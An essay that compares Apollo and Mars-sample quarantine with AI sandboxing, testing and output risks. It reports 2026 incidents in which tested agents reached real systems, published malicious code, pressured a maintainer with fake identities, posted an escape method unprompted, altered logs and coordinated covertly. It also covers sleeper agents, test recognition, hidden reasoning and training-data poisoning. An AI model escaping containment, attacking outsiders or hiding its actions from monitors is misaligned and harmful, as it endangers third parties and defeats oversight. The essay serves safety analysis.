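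A second cause was that many staff did not believe in the danger. They thought the Moon was too hostile for life, and they knew the capsule would already have been opened at sea. Strict precautions in Houston therefore seemed pointless, and many breaches went unreported. The council contrasted this with laboratories that handle known pathogens, where workers have an obvious reason to be careful. It thought managers of a future quarantine would need a plan with no gaps, and would have to explain it to everyone involved rather than just give orders.

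Unnecessary complexity also made the work harder. The council traced many of the laboratory's worst problems to the F-201 and its gloves, and found that keeping the rocks in a vacuum had done "no particular good". In 1970 NASA switched to simpler cabinets filled with dry nitrogen, but their pressure was slightly higher than the room's, which protected the rocks rather than the staff. To avoid repeating the mistake, the council advised against handling the first Mars samples at Martian temperature and pressure.

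### What officials knew

According to Degroot's archival work, the officials understood these weaknesses. CTV News reports that they privately agreed the Apollo missions would release lunar microbes on Earth if the Moon had any. In public they were more confident. NASA's deputy administrator told Congress in 1966 that the agency "must not take any risks", and its scientists promised every precaution at a press conference in December 1968. Hodge's inspectors reported their long list of deficiencies that month.

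The possibility of contamination was discussed publicly. The National Academy of Sciences had published the report of the 1964 conference, and popular magazines covered the laboratory in late 1968. But Degroot found that NASA largely hid containment failures from the public, and the historian Jordan Bimm called the quarantine "security theatre".

Degroot attributes the flawed quarantine mainly to managers' fear that a delay would let Soviet cosmonauts reach the Moon first. That fear explains why they accepted a weak quarantine, but not why they exaggerated its strength. Without accurate information, the public could not judge whether the landing was worth the risk.

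### The case for NASA

The laboratory did better at its other job, examining and distributing the samples, which the National Research Council judged generally successful. Outside scientists received their first pieces within weeks. Staff sawed or broke some Apollo 11 rocks in open air with ordinary tools, but a panel of outside scientists soon obtained cleaner ones.

Most experts also believed, correctly, that the Moon was sterile. Christopher Kraft, a NASA flight controller, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". On this view, NASA had no good reason to endanger three astronauts to guard against microbes that almost certainly did not exist.

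Whether that was a good trade depends on very uncertain numbers. In March 1966 Mueller told Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million, and in hearings later that year he put it at one in a billion. The world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969. If such material would have killed everyone, Mueller's figures imply 36 or 3.6 expected deaths, both more than the crew of three. If it had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the lower figure falls to 0.036. Hoisting the closed capsule would have caused about as many expected deaths if it had a 1.2% chance of killing all three astronauts. This comparison assumes that a closed capsule would have kept the organisms in, which the laboratory's record makes doubtful.

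By 1969 the engineers had good reasons to refuse to change the recovery plan. But NASA had known about the crane problem for almost three years and could have looked for a stronger crane or a different capsule design earlier. The choice between the astronauts' safety and the quarantine was so stark partly because NASA had waited so long.

### How to judge a quarantine

Apollo suggests several checks for anyone assessing containment. The first is to test it against the plausible case that is hardest to contain, which is not necessarily the deadliest. A harmless microbe that is small, durable and easily carried by air can test seals and filters better than a lethal one that soon dies outside its host.

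Inspectors should also follow the whole route. Suppose, for illustration, that organisms have a 50% chance of escaping during recovery and an independent 10% chance of escaping from the laboratory. The chance of at least one escape is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 55%

A perfect laboratory would reduce the overall risk only to 50%, whereas halving the risk during recovery would reduce it to about 33%. NASA spent most of its effort on the laboratory, although the more obvious gap in containment was during recovery at sea.

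A record of breaches is useful only if people report them. The Houston staff had a strong reason not to, because anyone who admitted exposure could be quarantined for weeks. If staff report one breach in four, a laboratory with two in its log has probably had about eight. Managers therefore need ways to detect breaches that do not depend on staff reports, and they should not punish workers who do report them.

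Finally, the astronauts' good health is very weak evidence that the quarantine worked, because there may have been nothing to contain. If the chance that Apollo brought back a dangerous organism was one in a billion, even a useless quarantine would have ended without an outbreak 99.9999999% of the time. Degroot concluded that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". The rehearsals were far better evidence, because they showed how the equipment and staff performed whether or not the Moon had life.

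The same checks apply by analogy to a sandbox for an AI model. A test with a weak model, or one that has no reason to leave, is easier than the hardest plausible case. A developer that lets its most capable model attack the sandbox faces Hodge's problem, because the test itself could cause an escape. Skilled human attackers are a safer substitute, though they may miss a route the model would find. Engineers who think a model is harmless may also skip inconvenient precautions, as the staff in Houston did. But computers can log connections automatically, so an AI developer can rely less on people to report their own mistakes.

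## Testing and running AI isolation: the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the environment meant to hold them. Most of these tests measured hacking ability, so the operators had told the models to attack practice targets and had switched off safeguards used in the public versions. In some cases the model defeated a working barrier, but in others there was none because the operators had left the internet connected, by mistake or on purpose. News reports often called both kinds of case escapes.

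### Isolation that was never in place

Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for AI developers, runs capture-the-flag exercises in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a setting error that neither company knew about, and nobody had told the models to escape.

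Anthropic counted three incidents across six runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

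Anthropic found these incidents only by searching for them after OpenAI disclosed a more serious case on 21 July. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 runs and halted all its hacking tests, and on 27 July it told Irregular and the affected organisations. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. The search missed a set of runs that had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

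Other developers had used the same supplier, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, and Semafor reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Either way, three competing developers relied on Irregular's network settings, so a single error could affect all three.

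Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. According to Semafor, it has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Outside testers must now meet requirements set by Anthropic before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

The setting error let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they kept attacking them. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, because Claude kept describing the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added signs that the systems were real, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames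 biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

### Isolation that was partial by design

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Its barrier was meant to protect the institute's own systems, and no agent tried to break through it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

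In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

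The institute's general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution.

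UK AISI is right that this was not an escape, since the agents used a connection it had given them. That is only limited reassurance, because deciding whether to allow the connection was part of the containment. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is also introducing live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

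### Isolation that models defeated

Only one of these cases involved an instruction to escape. In April, Anthropic reported that a simulated user had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a secured sandbox and message the researcher running the test. The sandbox was meant to reach only a few chosen services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

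The model had been told to get out as part of the test, so the posts nobody had requested were the more worrying result. The model's weights were on a separate system, and the model did not show that it could reach them. Anthropic adjusted its training and added tests for this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model built for long tasks. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to IT Brief, the model took about an hour to find a weakness, whereas earlier models had stopped before finding one. The barrier had therefore seemed stronger than it was. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of its whole sequence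 of actions and then restored limited access.

The most serious case began in a test sandbox that OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated" and had tested and validated. Its only permitted connection was to an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of problems that require a model to exploit flaws in software. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service.

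OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. By then, agents that should have been working separately had begun leaving each other messages. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next problem did not know how significant the activity was. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

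Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part. Agents also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility two days later. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning but had not applied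 it to these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have triggered an alert more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved and began building more isolated sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

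Some outside experts thought the original design was too weak. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University pointed out that the environment was not completely isolated from the internet, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI AI Model Escapes Test Environment and Accesses Company Systems*. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos wanted a complete air gap. Irregular argues that tests sometimes need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use it. That argument is weaker for ExploitGym, because OpenAI meant the connection only for installing software, which staff could have copied in beforehand.

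### Comparison with Apollo

Anthropic and Irregular made a mistake similar to that of NASA, whose managers certified their own parts of the lunar laboratory without an outside check. Each company assumed that internet access was off. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the error. Time was short here too, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

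OpenAI had checked its barrier, but the checks missed flaws that nobody knew about. Its more avoidable mistake was to resume testing in July before it understood what the agents had been doing. NASA at least used the faults found in its rehearsals to demand changes before the first landing.

Detection was late in the two longest-running cases.

| Tests | First known incident | When the operator recognised it | Public disclosure |
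|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's tests | January | 24 July for three incidents, August for the January one | 30 July for the first three |
| OpenAI's agents | 26 May | Partly in late May, fully on 19–20 July | 21 July |
| UK AISI's challenge | 25 July | 28 July | Early August |

In Houston many breaches went unrecorded because staff did not report them, whereas the AI operators had records but did not read them in time. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags almost everything. The harmful runs made up fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and usually went wrong only after hundreds of steps. When Anthropic tried some new automated monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its targets were simulated.

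The AI companies have been much more open than NASA, which largely hid its containment failures from the public, but the companies still decide most of what outsiders can see. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI and covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the warning signs in May. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report omits the prompt given to the agents.

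Early disclosures have warned of incidents better than they have explained them. OpenAI first said that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted information about the automated scorer, so that it would accept those answers as legitimate. They did not need this information, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to pass. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and allow independent investigations of the worst ones.

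These failures left evidence, whereas no one could tell whether the lunar quarantine worked, because the Moon was sterile. Investigators had network logs, the models' written reasoning and damage to real systems, and Anthropic could rerun parts of an incident under different conditions. Such evidence needs protection, because some of OpenAI's agents worked on altering the logs of their own actions, and an agent in the British test edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

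### How often isolation fails

The disclosed cases show that all three kinds of failure happen, but not how often. The British institute's rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) comes from a single challenge with open internet access and some faulty prompts. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) and 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). The runs were also not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

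The incident rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on the denominator. Six runs out of the first 141,006 is about one in 23,500. With the January run added, seven out of 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included much material unrelated to hacking tests. Neither rate measures how often operators misconfigure a sandbox. If one setting error exposed thousands of runs, it was a single isolation failure, regardless of how many of the models went on to attack anyone.

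Public cases come only from organisations that looked for incidents and chose to publish them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Others may have gone unnoticed. But tests with safeguards removed probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, it found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

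The rate also depends on the model. Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

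## Testing the contents before release

Scientists can release a Mars sample from high containment if they sterilise it, or if they test it and conclude that it is safe. NASA and ESA assembled a team to plan the testing. *Mars sample return campaign* (McDonnell, Teece and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-step protocol that the team proposed after a year of work ending in August 2024. The agencies were still considering the protocol in May 2026, by which time the mission that needed it had lost its funding.

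### Searching for life instead of harm

The 1978 design for the Antaeus station included exposing living cells from more than 100 species to Martian material. None of the new protocol's three steps does this. The team that wrote it found no practical test, or series of tests, that would rule out Martian microbes. Most microbes on Earth are hard to grow in a laboratory, and an unknown organism would probably be even harder. The protocol therefore tests for organic molecules that only life would produce, and treats them as a possible hazard unless they came from Earth.

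| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much does the material vary within and between tubes? | Scientists decide how many subsamples to test |
| 2 | Can chemistry without life explain the organic molecules? | If not, testing moves to step 3 |
| 3 | Is the signal ancient or recent, and is it from Mars or Earth? | A recent Martian signal keeps the sample in containment |

The second step depends on the "abiotic baseline", the mix of organic molecules that forms without life (Teece, Beaty and colleagues, 2025, *The abiotic background as a central component*). Organic molecules occur throughout the solar system, but organisms make a few kinds in bulk and link them into long chains. Some meteorites, for example, contain dozens of kinds of amino acid, often with similar amounts of the left-handed and right-handed versions. Earth's organisms build their proteins from about 20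 kinds, almost all left-handed. A Martian organism might use a different set, but scientists could still notice a suspiciously narrow selection. The method assumes that any Martian life is carbon-based.

In the third step, scientists estimate the signal's age from how far its molecules have decayed. Radiation and oxidising chemicals on the Martian surface break down proteins and nucleic acids quickly in geological terms, so intact long chains would suggest recent life. The team considers fossils harmless because they are very unlikely to reproduce.

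To rule out contamination, scientists would compare the signal with a catalogue of microbes and chemicals collected from the spacecraft and its clean rooms before launch. If doubt remained, they would read the sequence of any chains directly and search databases of Earth life for a match. The team decided against PCR, the usual way of copying DNA until there is enough to read, because it can introduce contamination and would work only if Martian life uses DNA like ours.

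This check could also wrongly clear something dangerous. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that life on Earth and Mars might share building blocks, perhaps because meteorites once carried microbes between them. Testers could then mistake a Martian microbe for contamination from Earth. The protocol treats a sequence with no match as potentially hazardous, but a near match would be harder to judge.

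A recent Martian signal triggers a "hold and review", in which the sample stays in containment while experts decide what to do. The team found no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry is alive and able to reproduce, so a sample could remain in containment for a long time. Laboratories can relax containment once they understand a biological material, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*, but understanding an organism that nobody can grow may take years.

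### How many clean subsamples are enough?

Testing uses up rock, and each of Perseverance's samples weighs only about 10 to 25 grams. Scientists therefore have to judge the contents of a whole tube from small pieces.

If a share f of the rock contains detectable life and scientists test n random pieces, the chance that every piece looks clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper bound on f of roughly 3/n. The same rule applies to repeated trials of a sandbox. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) uses this rule to put an upper limit on how many microbes from Earth could survive Martian conditions.

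| Clean pieces | Largest contaminated share still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

At 50 milligrams each, 300 pieces would use up an entire 15-gram core. Even a 1% bound would leave some risk, because a single organism that can reproduce might be enough to cause harm. Instruments also miss small amounts of biological material. McDonnell and colleagues mention a sequencing method that could identify species from 2 picograms of DNA, but that is about the amount in 400 typical bacteria.

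The calculation also assumes that each piece is an independent draw. If a core had ten equal layers and one was full of microbes, thirty pieces taken at random from the whole core would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing that layer. If all thirty came from three randomly chosen layers, the chance would be 70%, however many pieces came from each. Three pieces from every layer would be certain to include the microbes. This is why the protocol begins by studying variation. Scientists can also learn little about one tube from clean results in another, because the two may hold different kinds of rock.

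The team's own rule for release is Bayesian. It starts with an estimate of how likely a hazard is and revises that estimate after each result. Samples stay in containment until the remaining risk falls below a threshold. Cressie (2025), in *Mars Sample Return MSR mission Bayesian statistics for planetary protection*, gave one in a million as an example. He explained that the number of subsamples depends on the threshold and three other quantities, and that the best number is found by simulation. McDonnell and colleagues cite the model as unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet check it.

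A simplified version shows what drives the answer. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a tube contains life, and let d be the chance that a single piece would reveal it. After n clean results, the chance that the tube contains life is:

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The next table shows how many clean pieces would bring this down to one in a million.

| Chance of life before testing | d = 50% | d = 10% | d = 1% |
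|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 111 | 1,157 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 66 | 688 |

Someone who starts by putting the chance of life at one in a million needs no tests to meet the threshold. The result can therefore depend mostly on the starting estimate, even though the threshold sounds strict, and nobody knows what that estimate should be. The value of d is also a guess, because it depends on how Martian life would be spread through the rock.

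### What sterilisation destroys

Sterilising a sample first avoids much of this argument, but greatly reduces what scientists can learn from it. In *Planning Implications Related to Sterilization-Sensitive Science Investigations Associated with Mars Sample Return*, Velbel, Cockell and colleagues (2021) assessed two heat treatments (three hours at 180°C and half an hour at 250°C) and a gamma-ray dose of 1 million grays, about 40 times the usual dose for medical equipment.

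Sterilisation would ruin 86% of the measurements planned for investigating living or recent organisms, but 115 of the 160 measurements (72%) of Mars's geology, past water and atmosphere would still be possible. The loss of biological information is unavoidable because sterilisation kills by breaking the chemical bonds that hold the evidence of life. Heat also drives water out of minerals and can reset some of the natural clocks that scientists use to date rocks.

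Scientists could sterilise some pieces for geology and study others untreated inside the laboratory. The National Research Council accepted this in 1997, provided that staff sterilised anything that left the laboratory before the safety tests were complete. Velbel and colleagues also favour extracting organic molecules with solvents and acid at about 100°C, which should make the extract safe to study elsewhere. If a sample fails its safety tests, all work that needs unsterilised rock has to happen in containment, so the laboratory would need more instruments.

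### Proof only for familiar life

Engineers test sterilisation on the toughest organisms they know. *Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* (Craven, Winters and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which starts with a million resistant bacterial spores. Engineers find a treatment time that leaves no survivors and then double it. If the first half cuts the population by a factor of 10⁶, the full treatment cuts it by 10¹², which leaves an average of 10⁻⁶ survivors. Manufacturers use this method to meet the one-in-a-million standard for medical items.

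Nobody can run this test on a Martian organism. If one took three times as long to kill as the spores, the same treatment would cut its numbers by a factor of only 10⁴, leaving 100 survivors out of a million.

Craven and colleagues were considering Martian dust outside the sealed containers, but the same uncertainty applies to the cores. They argued that Martian life probably relies on the same kinds of chemical bonds as life on Earth, so a process that breaks those bonds should work on both. This assumption is reasonable and covers organisms with unfamiliar genes or proteins. The group did not focus on more exotic life, which it thought would be harder to predict.

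Even on Earth, some things can be harder to inactivate than spores. Prions, for example, are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and they contain no DNA for radiation to damage. Seto, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) therefore studied how to inactivate stable protein particles with heat, in *Heat inactivation of stable proteinaceous particles for future sample return mission architecture*. More heat or radiation adds a safety margin but also destroys more of what scientists want to study.

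### From subsamples to test prompts

AI developers also rely on a small sample, testing a model on perhaps thousands of tasks to infer how it will behave on the billions that users may give it. As with the layered core, the sample can miss the danger, because dangerous behaviour may appear only in rare conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Any number of tests set in 2023 could have found no flaws. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

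AI developers also have no equivalent of the abiotic baseline. A chemical signal that only life could produce is enough to keep a rock in containment, but every useful model has abilities that somebody could misuse, so testers have to decide how much ability is too much.

The largest difference is that a model may recognise a test and act differently, which a rock cannot do. Suppose a model recognises 95% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, only 150 of the tests were informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use is 3/150, or 2%, rather than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results provides a bound.

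### How well models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked leading models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that the best score across nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. People scored 0.92 overall in the original study.

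These figures are approximate. *EvalDetectBench*, a newer benchmark, revises two of the earlier study's assumptions: that the same questions suit every model, and that it does not matter which model wrote a transcript. The choice of questions and the model that wrote the transcript both affected the scores.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute measures prompted and unprompted recognition separately in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by questioning models directly and by searching their reasoning and replies for mentions of testing. It warns that models may inevitably recognise some tests. Many of its tests involve high-stakes tasks for which people probably do not yet use AI, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.

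Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 responses from each of six models and found that more than 93.9% of the responses did not mention being tested. Yet the researchers could distinguish tests from ordinary use by reading the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

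There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned being tested more often. When the researchers altered its reasoning, covert actions became less common if they made it aware of being tested and more common if they made it unaware. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

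A model can also make the opposite mistake, as Claude did in 2026 when it attacked real systems that its reasoning described as simulated.

### Training that hides the evidence

Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but training can make that reasoning less informative. Google described an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers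 found a similar effect when they penalised a model's reasoning on purpose. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating on coding tasks but stopped revealing its intention.

The equivalent for a Mars sample would be a treatment that destroyed the molecules instruments detect but left the organism alive. That would be worse than no treatment, because scientists would trust the clean result. A developer that trains a model to pass a particular test has a similar problem, and needs other tests that it did not use in training.

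### Removing dangerous knowledge

The closest counterpart to sterilisation would be removing a dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model intact. One method, called unlearning, alters a model after its main training. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues used it to cut a small model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point.

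A low score does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied these answers, so the weights must still have contained much of the information.

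Filtering the training data is more durable, because the model never learns the material. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent with internet access might look up and use what its training had left out.

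Filtering suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but finding and exploiting a software flaw takes largely the same skill as finding and fixing one. Removing that skill would make the model less useful, much as sterilising a rock with heat destroys the evidence that scientists want. A developer also cannot count on filtering to stop a model from tending to take hidden shortcuts, because the model can learn this from the way it is rewarded.

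The removal mainly has to withstand clever prompts, unless the developer publishes the weights, in which case it also has to withstand retraining by anyone with a copy.

### Copying, rerunning and looking inside

AI developers have some advantages that no laboratory testing Mars samples will have. Testing gradually uses up a rock core, and a biologist cannot repeat an experiment on a piece that is gone. A developer can copy a model exactly and run as many tests as it can afford, including ones that damage the copy. It can also replay a situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did after Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

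Developers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, and interfere with that recognition. In its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though generally no more common than in earlier models. This is a strong way to address the problem because it does not rely on what the model writes about itself.

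The method is not yet reliable enough to settle whether a model is safe. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use fell below chance in several model layers, especially in the Olmo family. Even a clear signal may partly reflect superficial differences, such as the tidy formatting of test questions, that don't affect behaviour. Suppressing the signal helps to check this, but only if researchers have found the right pattern and can suppress it without otherwise disrupting the model. Good behaviour that persists without the signal is then better evidence of safety than thousands more tests that the model might recognise.

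## Letting information out

Scientists can publish almost everything they learn about a Martian rock without letting any of the rock out of the laboratory. They can date a mineral, photograph a grain or list the amino acids in a core, and share the results without any risk of infection. Planetary protection therefore limits the release of particles of material but not data.

Developers, by contrast, run an AI system for its output. A chemist who asks a model how to make a drug intends to follow the answer, which makes a good answer useful and a wrong or malicious one harmful. A developer that held back all output would prevent this harm but would have no reason to run the model. Developers can still lock up the weights, as the laboratory locks up the rock. But the output is both the useful product and a route to harm, so a barrier can separate good answers from bad ones only if someone or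 something judges what each answer will do.

### The genome exception

In biology, one kind of measurement, the genetic sequence, could itself become a hazard. In *Chemical Synthesis of Poliovirus cDNA* (2002), Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence of about 7,500 letters, without any natural virus to copy. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, built a bacterium's genome of about a million letters. They had to put it into a living cell of a closely related species, because a genome does nothing until a cell reads it.

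The last step of the testing protocol for Mars samples may involve reading the sequence of any long chain molecules in the rock. Someone outside the laboratory could then, in principle, use the sequence file to build an organism that had never left it. The sample would have to contain an organism whose chains were similar enough to DNA or RNA for machines on Earth to make, and the builder would need a cell able to read them. Cells on Earth could not read the chains of a microbe with unfamiliar biochemistry, and a Martian virus would need a Martian host. The danger is more plausible if meteorites once carried life between the planets, though even the Venter team needed a cell from a close relative of the bacterium it built.

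The laboratory could also deal with this danger by withholding the sequence and publishing everything else, and most research on the rock would continue. An AI developer has no single file to withhold, because any of the AI's answers might be harmful.

### Answers, code and training text

A model's output can affect the world outside the container when people act on it. A doctor may change a dose or an engineer may change a setting because a model recommended it. This can go wrong even if nobody is hostile, and a mistake can spread widely if thousands of people ask the same model similar questions.

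Code can take effect without persuading anyone. Once a programmer has added it to a project, computers run it automatically, as 15 real systems did in 2026 with the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. Reading code before running it is an incomplete defence. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) that secretly added a back door to another program. The compiler also added the instructions for doing this to new copies of itself, so nobody could find them or the back door by reading the source code of either program.

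A model's output can also influence other models trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. An inspector reading the lists would have seen only numbers, but the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

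A small amount of harmful training text can also affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, which made all of them produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. Gibberish is harmless, and the researchers planted the documents deliberately, but the result suggests that a developer cannot rely on a large volume of other text to dilute bad text.

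Researchers have shown that a computer with no network connection can leak small amounts of data through physical side effects of its operation, so an air gap does not close every channel.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a 2010 paper, David Chalmers called a truly leakproof simulation "impossible, or at least pointless", because people outside must at least be able to observe it, and observation lets information out.

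Chalmers then considered the observers, who can release the system. A system that can talk to them can promise to cure diseases or end poverty if they let it out. Even one that cannot talk to them may be able to make them want to release it by how it behaves while they watch. It needs to know something about people to do this. Chalmers therefore concluded that designers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They would have to withhold human writing, avoid all conversation and remove any hint that the simulated world had a designer.

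Developers break these rules from the start with today's language models, because they train them on enormous amounts of human writing and then talk to them all day. Chalmers thought a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. But he thought people could probably observe earlier systems for a time without giving them control over the world. His argument shows that some channel must stay open, but not how narrow it can be.

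### Machines that only answer questions

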